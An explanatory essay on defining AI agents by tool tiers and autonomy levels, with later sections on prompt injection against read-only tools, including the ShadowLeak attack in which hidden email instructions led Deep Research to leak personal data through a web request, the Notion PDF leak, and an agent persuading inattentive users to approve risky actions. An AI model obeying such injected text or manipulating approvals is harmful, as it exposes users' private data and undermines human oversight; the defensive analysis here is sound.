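# Defining Autonomous AI Agents by the Tools They Can Use

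## Tools and the five tiers of access

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks. The model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, takes in text and images and produces text. To do anything else, such as look up a train time, delete a file or pay for a sofa, it must call a tool, which is a function outside the model that reads from, computes on or changes something.

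Companies and governments have to decide which AI systems count as autonomous agents and which rules should apply to them. One proposal ranks tools in tiers, from looking things up at the bottom to spending money at the top, and classifies each system by the highest tier it can use. A search assistant would then face light rules or none, and an assistant that can pay for things would face the strictest.

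### How a tool call works

A developer gives a model a tool by describing it. In the format used in OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the description consists of a name, a note on when to use the tool, and a schema, which lists the tool's inputs and their types. A weather tool might be named "get_weather" and take a single input, the location. The description goes into the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output.

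Between the model and the tool sits the harness, the software that connects a model to its instructions, tools and execution environment and runs its tool calls. A call then proceeds like this:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request together with the tool descriptions.
2. The model either answers in ordinary text or outputs a tool call, which names one of the tools and fills in its inputs in a fixed format.
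3. The harness reads the call, checks it against whatever limits the developer has set, and runs the code behind the tool.
4. The harness adds the result to the context and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
5. The model answers, or outputs another call, and the cycle repeats until it produces a final answer or something stops it.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The code for some tools runs on the developer's machines, while the code for others, such as web search, runs on Anthropic's servers. There, the model may go through several rounds of searching before the developer's application gets any response. In both cases, the model receives the tool's description and the result of the call, but not the code.

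Suppose a user wants to tell a colleague, Bob, that Thursday's meeting has moved to three o'clock. A model without tools can write the email, but the user has to copy it into a mail program and press send. Then the developer adds a "send_email" function with two inputs, the recipient and the body, like the one in OpenAI's guide. The model now writes the same message in a tool call with Bob's address. The harness passes the message to a mail server and adds the server's confirmation to the model's context, and the model writes a reply confirming that Bob has the email. The model itself hasn't changed, but a program now acts on its output without the user first deciding whether to send it.

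### The five tiers

Tools in common use fall into five tiers if one sorts them by how far their effects reach beyond the conversation.

1. Read-only search. The system can look things up and change nothing. Anthropic, in *Web tools*, describes two such tools: web search, which runs a search-engine query and returns ranked results, and web fetch, which retrieves the contents of a particular address.

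2. Sandboxed code execution. The model writes programs, and they run in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to the surrounding machine or network except where the operator allows it. The sandbox in Anthropic's *Code execution tool* is a Linux container with one processor, 5 GiB of memory and no internet connection. The model can run Python and shell commands there and work on files that the user uploads.

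3. Control of files and computers. Here the model works on a machine that somebody uses for other things. Anthropic publishes ready-made definitions for tools that run shell commands, edit files, and operate a desktop or a browser. The developer's own application carries out the calls, so the reach of these tools depends on the machine the developer connects.

4. Messages to outsiders. The system can contact people and organisations other than its user. Dots, the assistants that OpenAI launched in September 2026, can notice that a television the user bought has dropped in price and start a refund request with the store once the user approves, an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

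5. Payments. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, lets dots buy things. The user reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase and approves with a check such as a fingerprint scan, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*. The payment network then issues a token that stands in for the card, so that neither the agent nor the shop ever has the real card number.

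A system's tier depends on how it has been set up, so two systems running the same model can be in different tiers. Each dot, for example, has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) explains that OpenAI at first offered Wallet only to Pro subscribers in the United States. Dots themselves are now available worldwide on the cheaper Plus plan. A dot is in tier 5 if its owner has set up Wallet and in tier 4 otherwise.

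### Perception, reasoning and action

The five tiers refine a division of tools that researchers already use. In January 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held a workshop on agent tools with about 140 experts. NIST's summary, *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, sorts tools by what they enable a model to do. Perception tools, such as internet search or a company database, let it take in its environment. Reasoning tools, such as scratchpads, calculators, simulations and memory, help it think beyond what it can do in a single pass. Action tools let it affect the environment directly, by logging in to a site, operating a computer, posting on social media, making a phone call or moving a robotic arm.

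*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) applied the same division to 177,436 publicly available tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most common open standard for connecting tools to agents. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools' share of total use rose from 27% to 65%, largely because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a computer or browser. Stein measured use by downloads and could not observe whether agents then called the tools, so the figures are better evidence of what developers install than of what agents do. Still, unused downloads are unlikely to explain so large a shift. Among action tools for high-stakes work that had users worldwide, the most popular package lets an agent use Google's office software to send email and manage permissions in a digital workspace.

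The threefold division fits the five tiers unevenly, because search is perception and the other four tiers are all action. NIST classes even a sandboxed code interpreter as action, alongside file operations, although it counts calculators and simulations as reasoning. This is odd, because sandboxed code can do the same work as a calculator. The first example in Anthropic's documentation for its code execution tool computes the mean and standard deviation of the numbers from one to ten in an isolated container. A code interpreter with a network connection, however, can do nearly anything a computer can. The five tiers therefore give sandboxed code its own level. They also separate editing a file from emailing a stranger or spending money, all of which the threefold division counts as action.

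Workshop participants did not settle on a single scheme but named seven ways to classify tools, including by how severe and how reversible the possible harms are, how easily someone can monitor a tool's effects, and how much discretion the agent has in using it. NIST worked out a second table that classifies tools by two of these: whether they can only read, can write within limits or can write freely, and whether the operator trusts the environment. For example, a coding agent in a trusted repository can write freely, while a research agent on the open web can only read material that anyone could have written. A single ranking of tiers does not show whether the environment is trusted.

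### Credentials, egress and prompt injection

The environment matters because a tool's name is rarely enough to determine what the tool can reach. A browser tool can read public pages without a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on an account or service. With a saved login, the same tool can act as the account's owner. *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI's guide for corporate security teams, warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorized to take there.

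Egress means the outbound network connections that a sandbox or agent may make. Anthropic's code execution container allows none. In some business versions of Claude's desktop app, web fetch can reach only addresses on an allowlist the customer sets.

Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that a model reads and wrongly obeys as an instruction. In OpenAI's example, a coding agent is asked to fix a bug in a private repository. A file in the repository contains instructions to install unapproved software and switch off a security test. The user asked for neither, but the instructions arrive in the same context as the user's request. OpenAI considers written instructions to the agent a weak defence on their own. It recommends controls outside the model: repository rules that block the change, and permissions that let the agent propose a fix but not merge it.

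According to Stein, an agent is more likely to encounter hostile instructions when it reads the open web or uses other general-purpose tools, but it can act on them only if it also has tools for acting. This matters for any ranking of tools, because an agent can pick up hostile instructions through a low-tier tool and do the damage with a high-tier one.

### Why rank tools at all

The proposal's appeal is mostly practical. A developer has to declare a tool before a model can call it, so a list of the system's tools exists in plain text. An auditor, customer or regulator can read that list without examining the model's internals, which nobody can yet do with much confidence. The list shows the system's action space, the set of actions its tools let it take. It doesn't show how far the system proceeds without a person directing it, which depends on its configuration.

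Developers can also restrict access to individual tools. OpenAI's programming interface has an "allowed_tools" setting that lets a developer include a full set of tools in a request but limit the model to some of them. A company could let its support agent search tickets but not issue refunds, without retraining or replacing anything. OpenAI's security guide recommends considering each capability separately, because searching tickets, changing records, sending messages outside the company and administering a service carry different risks, even when one familiar product offers all of them. It advises treating each integration as "a capability grant, not a convenience" and keeping an inventory of what each one can do. The inventory needs to be kept current because a connector that can only read data today may gain write access in its next update.

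Classifying agents by their tools gives regulators a common vocabulary and something to count. NIST argues that shared categories would help developers tell their customers what an agent can do, and would help outside researchers report flaws. Stein's work included a trial with the UK's financial authorities that monitored tools for financial transactions. Such monitoring can detect a new kind of agent activity while it is still spreading among software developers. For example, an unofficial Google Calendar tool appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built one into its app and eight months before OpenAI did.

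A ranking would also make it possible to write policies that allow very strong reasoning but restrict independent action. A government might want the best available model to work on drug design or tax law and still insist that a person carry out whatever the model recommends. Tool access seems like a natural place to draw that line. Part of the reason, according to Stein, is that the underlying model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, while the tools determine whether that tendency leads to harmful acts. Stein notes that an agent with only reasoning tools can deceive its users but cannot act itself. This reduces the risk, but by less than it might seem, because a person who trusts a deceptive recommendation may carry it out.

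There are early reasons to doubt that the ranking of the five tiers tracks risk. In Stein's scheme, general-purpose action tools such as computer control widen an agent's action space the most, and a narrow tool for sending cryptocurrency widens it only somewhat. The five tiers, however, put payments above computer control. Stein's scheme ranks tools by breadth, while the tiers rank them by the stakes of a single act, and it is not obvious which order a rule should follow. The bottom of the ranking raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI's guide points out that reading sensitive data may change nothing in a system, yet a disclosure cannot always be undone.

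The ranking may not work for general-purpose tools, such as a shell, a code interpreter or a web browser, which give access to an environment without fixed limits. Stein mentions three ways for ChatGPT to get into a user's Google Drive. The user can enable a dedicated Drive tool, provide a browser tool and the login, or provide a code execution tool and an access token. All three give access to the same files, but the word "Drive" appears in the list of tools only in the first case.

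## Whether a list of tools shows how autonomous a system is

Classifying a system by its most powerful tool makes sense only if the list of tools reveals whether the system is an autonomous agent. A defender of the ranking might argue as follows:

1. An autonomous agent is a system that can change the world without supervision.
2. A system's tools fix what it can change.
3. So a system's tools fix whether it is an autonomous agent.

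The conclusion does not follow, even if both premises are true. On this definition, an autonomous agent must be able to change something without supervision. Tools are relevant to whether a system can change something, but nothing in the argument connects them to whether it is supervised. The premises support only a weaker claim, that a system without tools for changing things is not an autonomous agent. A regulator could still use that claim to exempt many systems by checking their lists of tools. But even this weaker claim depends on the premises.

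### What makes a system an agent

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an agent, according to *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir's (2026) review of 21 peer-reviewed articles on the subject. Singapore's January 2026 framework for agentic AI also states that there is no consensus on what an agent is, though it gives searching the web and creating files as examples of what agents do.

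Most definitions ask for more than unsupervised change. A standing order at a bank moves money every month with nobody watching, and nobody calls it an agent. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, needed a working test to decide which products belonged in a public catalogue of agents. They started with 95 candidates and admitted 30. Besides tests of a product's impact and availability, each had to meet four conditions:

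- Autonomy: it makes consequential decisions without continuous input from the user.
- Goal complexity: it can take a high-level request without step-by-step instructions and reliably make at least three tool calls by itself.
- Environmental interaction: it has write access to a computer and can choose which tools to use.
- Generality: it can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

A list of tools shows whether a system has write access and gives some hint of how general it is, but it does not show whether the system chooses among its tools or follows a script, or how often it stops to ask the user. The list is more useful for ruling out systems that are not autonomous agents, such as a chatbot that only searches the web. Staufer and colleagues also distinguish such chatbots from browser agents that can carry out transactions.

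### What tools determine

The premise that tools determine what a system can change is close to Stein's view that tools define an agent's action space. The premise is roughly right, but it leaves out the environment and the people who read the system's output.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe agents by four properties, each graded from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and affect an environment. Goal complexity is how far a system can break a goal into subgoals and balance them, and generality is the range of tasks it can do.

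Efficacy is the property closest to tool access. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade it by how much control a system has within its environment and how consequential that environment is. A system with constrained powers gets a 1 in a simulation and a 3 in the physical world. The same shell tool might likewise deserve a low grade in a disposable container and a high one on a hospital's server, so a list of tools that doesn't describe the environment leaves out one of the two factors in the grade.

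They place mediated environments, where a system has effects only through people, between simulated and physical ones. ChatGPT-3.5 without any tools gets a 2 for efficacy because its answers influence what people think and decide. This weakens the premise but doesn't refute it, since a person can decline to act on an answer.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded four real systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
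|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The range of effects a system can have does not determine its autonomy. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same grade for autonomy, but AlphaGo could affect only a board game, while Claude could control a browser and call other software. ChatGPT-3.5 had more effect on the world than AlphaGo but less autonomy, since AlphaGo picked its own moves without asking anyone.

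These grades are two researchers' judgments of four systems, three of them now old, so they illustrate the distinction but don't measure it. They also don't show how much tools contribute, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had tools that ChatGPT-3.5 lacked but was also a stronger model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attribute its higher goal complexity to better reasoning.

### The same tools at five levels of autonomy

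Stein gives examples of how configuration changes a system's autonomy. Voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri ask the user for input at most steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can take many steps from one prompt. Its settings file controls which actions it may take without asking for permission, and a mode named "dangerously-skip-permissions" removes the checks.

Stein treats goal complexity as separate from action space and autonomy because it depends on the underlying model and its memory. A customer-service agent built on the older model GPT-4 could have the same tools as a research agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. The first typically handles a simple request and retains nothing from earlier ones, while the second can make steady progress on a long project.

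The most careful demonstration that tools don't set autonomy comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a choice the developer makes. To show this, they hold everything else constant. Their imaginary agent can navigate a screen, browse the web, run code and write documents, on a computer it shares with the user. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The same agent can then work at any of five levels, which take their names from the user's role:

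1. Operator. The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when asked, and completes lines of code.
2. Collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over any of the agent's tasks.
3. Consultant. The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user which areas to explore and whether the references look reliable. The user can comment or pause it but cannot take over.
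4. Approver. The agent works alone and stops only when it is stuck, needs a password, or reaches an action that requires the user's approval.
5. Observer. The agent carries on until the report is finished. The user can read a log of its activity and press an emergency off-switch.

All five versions are in tier 3 of the tool ranking because the agent can run code and edit files on a computer that somebody uses. The tools and the tier are the same whether the user approves every step or none, but the consequences of a mistake can differ. Suppose the agent misunderstands the request and decides to delete a folder of old datasets. A user who approves every step sees the command first and can refuse it, but if the user approves nothing, the folder is gone before anyone reads the log.

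A system with few tools can also be highly autonomous. Feng and colleagues describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs continuously in the background, doing many sums with nobody watching. They say it has high autonomy but low agency, by which they mean the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Commercial deep research systems are highly autonomous because they direct their own searches for long stretches, but they are near the bottom of the ranking because they only read.

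If the list of tools doesn't show how autonomous an agent is, evaluators need another way to measure it. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body test the agent and certify the highest level at which it can operate. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and it counts as level 5 if it reaches a required success rate. Otherwise a person starts granting approvals, then gives advice, and so on down the levels until the agent reaches that rate.

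The test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, not how much supervision its developer has built in. An unreliable agent with no approval checks would fail the first round and get a lower level, even though in use it would run unsupervised and make mistakes. An inspector would also have to look at the agent's configuration.

Tools don't set an agent's level of autonomy, but a new tool is a good reason to check that level again. A certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and environment, and it would lapse if the developer changed any of them. A new tool for modifying a database, for example, creates new occasions on which the agent ought to ask for approval.

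### Tool access as a ceiling

A strong reply in defense of the ranking is that someone can switch off the approval requirement in a moment, while a system without a payment tool cannot pay for anything, however its owner configures it. On this view, the tier describes the worst a system could do, which regulators should care about.

An agent may have very little supervision in practice even if a user approves every step. Feng and colleagues imagine a safety test of whether an agent can earn money on its own. A level-5 agent would pass and a level-4 agent would fail because it stops to ask the user, but they point out that the two carry similar risks if the user only has to click "approve". They also worry that users will stop reading what they approve, and that an agent with goals of its own could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

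A tier can limit what a system does directly, but that limit is weaker than it looks because people can change tool lists quickly. One of Stein's examples of an ordinary installation is a single typed command that gives Claude Code control of a web browser. The owner of a personal computer can add a tool about as fast as they can turn off approvals, but a company that hosts an agent on its own servers can prevent users from adding a payment tool or skipping the approval step. Whether a limit holds seems to depend more on who can change it than on whether it restricts tools or requires approval.

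Classifying by the worst case has a drawback too, because it ignores the limits deployers place on agents. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents did so restrictively, typically allowing at most ten steps before a person intervened. A rule based only on tools would treat these deployments like unattended ones, and companies would have no regulatory reason to keep a person involved. It would make more sense to treat the tier as an upper limit and record the approval setting next to it, at least where the user can't change that setting.

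### A payment tool that makes one call

The ceiling can also be far too high. A small company's accounts program might pass an electricity bill to a language model once a month. The model reads the amount and calls a payment tool. The program then pays that amount to the supplier, whose account number is written into the code. Nobody approves the payment. Because the system has a payment tool, it is in tier 5, along with an assistant that can shop anywhere.

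An accounting program that makes one call, makes no choices, and can't adapt to another task would not qualify for the *AI Agent Index*. By Feng and colleagues' definition, it is highly autonomous because no user is involved, but it has hardly any agency. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's terms, it has minimal goal complexity and a single speciality.

The system's safety is a separate matter and depends on which inputs the model fills in. If the recipient is fixed and the amount is capped, the worst outcome is an overpayment that the supplier can refund. If the model also copies the account number from the bill, a thief could use a forged bill to take the money in a single call. The company should then have strict payment safeguards, even though the system is no more of an agent than before. Calling it an autonomous agent doesn't strengthen the case for those safeguards and could bring in irrelevant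 rules about planning and oversight.

Stein's own study shows how easy it is to confuse the two ideas. Stein scored payment tools from 0 to 4 for what the study calls payment autonomy. A tool that only shows past payments gets a 1, one that creates a payment request gets a 2, one that pays through a processor such as Stripe gets a 3, and one that moves money directly, as with cryptocurrency, gets a 4. The scale is useful for measuring how directly a tool moves money, but it doesn't measure autonomy as Stein defines it elsewhere in the paper. A script that sends one fixed cryptocurrency payment a month would use a higher-scoring tool than an agent that shops all day through Stripe.

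### Why two rankings place code so differently

The five tiers put sandboxed code execution second from the bottom, whereas *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) puts writing and running new code at the top.

Mitchell and colleagues define five levels by who controls the flow of the program. At the first level, the program only prints the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a developer has laid out. At the third, it selects a function and fills in the inputs. At the fourth, a multi-step agent also decides what to do next and when to stop, but a developer still determines which functions exist. At the fifth, which they call a fully autonomous agent, the model writes and runs the functions itself.

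The two rankings disagree because they measure different things. The tiers sort tools by how far their effects reach beyond the conversation, and a script in an offline container has no effects outside it. Mitchell and colleagues sort systems by how much of their behaviour a developer wrote in advance, and the model wrote that script itself. A bill-paying tool affects a bank account, but a developer wrote all of its code and could test it. Mitchell and colleagues know that an agent with access to a bank account could drain it, but their levels don't measure that danger, so such an agent could be two levels below one that draws charts in Python.

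The scale puts code at the top for security reasons. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can build in protections such as blocking contact with third parties. An agent that writes its own code can create security holes that no developer foresaw.

This is persuasive for code with a network connection or a saved password, but much less so for code in a sealed container. Mitchell and colleagues may not intend it to cover sealed containers. They argue against systems that write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", and a lack of internet access is a predefined constraint. By that wording, a well-sandboxed interpreter may fall short of full autonomy. The table that sets out their levels leaves out this condition, so the same interpreter counts as fully autonomous there.

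Their levels also leave out the user's approval. Mitchell and colleagues say that higher levels involve less input from the user and less code from the developer, as if the two always declined together. But a programmer can have an agent write every script and read each one before it runs. The developer has then written almost none of the code, but the user still controls all of it. Feng and colleagues would call that a low level of autonomy, while it would rank at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' table. Anyone who wants to regulate unsupervised action would need to add supervision to either ranking.

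### What 177,436 tools show about agents

Stein's study is the largest body of evidence on agents' tools and a good test of how much one can learn from them. Developers publish MCP tools in packages called MCP servers, each of which usually connects an agent to one program or environment.

Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and the registry Smithery and found 73,338 possible servers. Stein then removed duplicates and unpopular entries, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to remove pages that weren't working servers. This left 19,388 servers containing 177,436 tools. Stein used the same model to sort the tools in three ways: by whether they serve perception, reasoning or action; by whether they give access to a constrained environment, such as one company's service, or an unconstrained one, such as the web; and by the kind of work they support, using the US Department of Labor's database of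 occupations.

To estimate use, Stein took monthly download counts from two public software libraries, which covered 3,854 of the servers. The tools developers publish turn out to differ a good deal from the tools they download:

| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| General-purpose | 14.3% | 45.4% |
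| Narrow-purpose | 85.7% | 54.6% |

The first three rows divide the tools by what they do, and the last two divide the same tools by breadth. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of all downloads, and rose even more steeply among servers from registered companies, from 21% to 71%. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of all downloads. The two trends are closely linked. 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved tools for acting, such as controlling a browser or running code, while perception tools mostly stayed narrow.

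The number of public tools grew 36-fold between January 2025 and February 2026, and monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and about 90% of server downloads. Roughly half of the downloads whose location Stein could trace came from the United States.

Stein also estimated the stakes of the work, using a survey that asks employees how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or finances. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations such as systems administration. Finance is the exception, with far more tools than expected for such high-stakes work, and the number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. A tool can have lower stakes than the occupation it supports. The medical tools in the sample, for instance, process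 images but do not authorise prescriptions.

Download counts record only installations, and they miss copies that companies store internally and the ready-made connections inside apps like Claude's. Stein thinks the counts may mostly show what developers are trying out. IT tools make up 90% of downloads in the main data but 80% of use on Smithery, which suggests that the sample leans towards programmers.

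Two other features of the data cast more direct doubt on the exact headline figure of 65%. Stein counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, so a developer who installs a file server only to read documents also adds to the count for editing them. Downloads are also very concentrated. In one of the two libraries, 13 servers account for 79% of them, so mislabeling a few popular servers could noticeably change the totals. The direction of change is more certain, because it also appears among company-made servers and because the growth comes from browser and computer control, which are hard to mistake for perception.

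These figures describe the action space, not autonomy, and Stein does not present them as a measure of autonomy. A developer who installs a browser tool may approve every click or none. The share of new servers with signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. People still publish these servers, but Stein expects the monitoring to stop being useful, even for describing the action space, once agents build their own tools as they need them. It would then be only trivially true that a system's tools determine what it can change, because nobody could list the tools in advance.

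The study also tested whether people can apply the categories consistently. Stein recruited 14 raters with graduate degrees in machine learning and had each label 100 items without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool serves perception, reasoning or action. Agreement among the raters was also good, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Six raters judged whether a server is general-purpose or narrow. They agreed with the model 72% of the time, and their kappa was only 0.3, which Stein describes as fair.

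A regulator could therefore expect experts to usually agree on whether a tool acts or only reads. They would disagree much more often about whether it is general-purpose, and general-purpose tools widen an agent's action space the most. The raters had nothing to gain from their answers, but a company facing stricter rules for general-purpose tools would have a reason to call its own tool narrow.

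## Read-only search and retrieval

Light rules may be enough for a system that can only look things up, depending on what counts as looking something up and how much harm the system can do by reading.

### What read-only means

A tool is read-only if it returns information and calling it is not a request to change anything. The definition depends on what the caller asks for because almost every read changes something. For example, opening a web page usually adds a line to the site's log, and clicking an advertisement often costs the advertiser money.

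Web standards use the same approach. Browsers and websites communicate through HTTP, in which each request names a method, such as GET to fetch a page or DELETE to remove something. According to MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, GET is "safe" because the browser isn't requesting any change, even if the server keeps statistics on the visit.

Developers can label an agent's tools as read-only. In the Model Context Protocol (2026), the connection standard whose tools Stein counted, the label "readOnlyHint" marks tools that don't modify their environment. A tool without this label is assumed to be able to make changes. A second label, "openWorldHint", marks tools, such as web search, that deal with an open-ended outside world. Developers can mislabel their tools, so auditors who rely on the labels may be misled, and the standard requires software to treat labels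 as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

### The open web, document stores and private accounts

A system with read-only tools may be reading any of three things:

- The open web. Anyone can publish a page, and a live request goes to a server that somebody else runs.
- A fixed document store, such as a company's product manuals. The operator chooses the documents and can keep all requests inside its own systems.
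- A user's private accounts, such as email, calendar and cloud storage. The contents are confidential, but outsiders can add to them, since anyone who knows an email address can write to it.

NIST's table of permissions and environments gives deep research, in which a system searches the web over many steps and writes a report, as its example of read-only access in an untrusted environment. For a trusted environment, its example is retrieval-augmented generation, which finds relevant passages in a document collection and adds them to the model's context. A mailbox fits neither category well, because it holds private information but also receives messages from people its owner may not trust. Like the table, the Model Context Protocol's two labels don't record whether data is private, so a tool that reads patients' records could have the same labels as one that reads a hospital's cleaning rota.

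### How a request discloses information

To read a web page, a system has to send a request containing text. The address of a page of search results, for example, usually includes the search terms. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses people request, so whoever runs a site can read anything in them. A person who looks up a rare disease discloses that interest to the search engine. An agent's request can disclose much more, because the agent may have the user's emails in its context and an attacker may have influenced what it writes.

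A search tool can be enough to leak data. In September 2025, Abi Raghuram reported that a PDF with hidden instructions could make the agent in Notion, an app for notes and documents, leak a client list through its web search tool. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, suggested that Notion could close this particular leak by making the tool accept only search terms, not web addresses.

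Web standards call a request "safe" if it doesn't ask the server to change anything, even if the request discloses data. *RFC 10008 on The HTTP QUERY Method* (RFC Editor, 2026) classifies QUERY, which became a proposed standard in June 2026, as safe even though clients use it to send content for the server to process. A network filter that allowed only safe requests could therefore let a whole document out.

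### Reads that change something

Even a read-only request can change data on a badly built website. In 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, which sped up browsing by fetching linked pages before the user clicked them. Some sites had put actions such as "delete this" behind ordinary links. Gruber (2005) quoted Jason Fried of the software company 37signals, who complained that Google was in effect clicking every link on the page. The program also bypassed the "Are you sure?" box that would have stopped a person. eWeek reported that a few users of 37signals' applications complained about deleted accounts, and that the company began blocking the program.

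Under web standards, the fault lay with the sites. According to MDN, each site's application must ensure that safe requests change nothing, because the server software underneath cannot enforce this. An agent that opens links while logged in to a user's account could still repeat the accident on any site with the same mistake, even if its only listed tool were a page reader. The danger is much smaller without a login, because few sites let anonymous visitors delete anything.

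### Hostile text in search results

Reading also exposes a model to prompt injection. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes two possible consequences. An attacker could make the system give a wrong answer, such as recommending the wrong product, or disclose something the user wanted to keep private.

OpenAI tested five kinds of attack, making about 200 attempts at each with text alone and 30 to 40 with images as well. Before OpenAI added safeguards, the success rates ranged from 1.5% to 4% for text and from 5% to 19% with images. Afterwards, only two attempts in the whole set succeeded. These are good results, but all five attacks tried to change the system's output, for example by making it answer "hacked" or advertise a website, and none tried to extract private data. To protect private data, OpenAI relied partly on a restriction outside the model. It wrote that deep research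 was not allowed to "navigate to or construct arbitrary URLs", so it could not put a secret into a web address. Less than four months later, outside researchers got deep research to put a secret into a web address.

### The ShadowLeak case

*ShadowLeak*, by researchers at the security company Radware, describes an attack on Deep Research, which had access to a user's Gmail and could open web pages. The attack used no tool for sending messages or editing files.

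In the researchers' example, the user asked for a report on the day's emails about a process for new employees. An email from the attacker contained instructions that the model could read but the user could not see. The model followed them, taking an employee's full name and address from another email and including them in a request for a page on the attacker's server. Nothing appeared on the user's screen, and an employer's network monitoring would have missed the leak because the request came from OpenAI's servers. Radware expected the same approach to work with other services users could connect, such as Google Drive, Outlook and GitHub.

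This proof of concept shows that the leak was possible, but it is not evidence that criminals used it. Radware reports that its final version worked every time in repeated tests, while OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reprints part of one of the emails and gives a success rate of 50%. Radware sent OpenAI a more reliable variant a day after its first report, which may explain the difference. Even the lower rate is alarming for a product that reads people's mail. The model refused the researchers' first attempts, but an attacker can keep rewriting an email until one version works.

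### What OpenAI changed

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Radware published its findings on 18 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*.

After the first fix, ChatGPT refused to add information to a web address, as eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* reports, but Radware found a way to leak data without altering any address. Radware reported this second flaw in September, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December. The flaw put data from Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub at risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

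In January 2026, OpenAI described a broader safeguard. It keeps an index of web addresses found by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations. An agent can open an address automatically only if it is already in the index, because an address that was public beforehand is unlikely to contain one user's secrets. Otherwise, the agent must try another site, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to proceed. OpenAI considered a list of reputable sites inadequate because many of those sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and because people who see frequent warnings learn to click through them. By March 2026, OpenAI was also checking searches and page visits in deep research for private information being sent to third parties.

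In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a researcher who reported a similar leak to OpenAI in 2023 calls the index a significant improvement but not a complete solution. Small amounts of information can still leak, and the safeguard protects only products whose developers remember to use it.

Anthropic also restricts which addresses Claude's web fetch tool can open. The tool can open an address that the user supplied or that appeared in earlier results, but not one that Claude composed. Willison considers this protection useful but incomplete, because developers often paste text from strangers into what the model receives as the user's message.

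None of these safeguards would change a system's tier. The companies have limited where the tools can send requests, and the tools are still read-only.

### Deep research as a test of the definition

Deep research combines high autonomy with read-only tools and can work for five to thirty minutes on a single request. OpenAI's version is technically in tier 2 because it can run Python in an offline sandbox, but the ShadowLeak attack used the browser and would have worked without the sandbox.

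A definition that reserved the term "autonomous agent" for higher tiers would therefore exclude systems that work unattended for half an hour. A defender of the ranking might accept this if the definition's purpose is to decide which systems need strict rules. A system that produces a report may not need them, however many steps it takes, because a person reads the report before acting on it.

That position is reasonable for deep research on public material, but it fails once the system can read a mailbox. OpenAI's security guide recommends looking at an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome it can produce before an independent person or system has to make another decision. When the agent reads only public pages, this is usually a misleading report, which the user can still check. If it also has access to a mailbox and the live web, the maximum effect is the disclosure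 of private emails, which can happen before the user reads any of the agent's output.

Autonomy also increases the risk by exposing the model to more text. Suppose one page in a thousand contained an injection that worked. A chatbot that summarised one page would have a 0.1% chance of following hostile instructions. A deep research system that read 100 pages would have a 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%, chance, with nobody checking the pages as it went. These numbers are invented, and real attacks cluster on particular sites and topics, but longer research generally means more exposure. How much an attacker gains from a successful injection depends on what else the system can read and where it can send requests.

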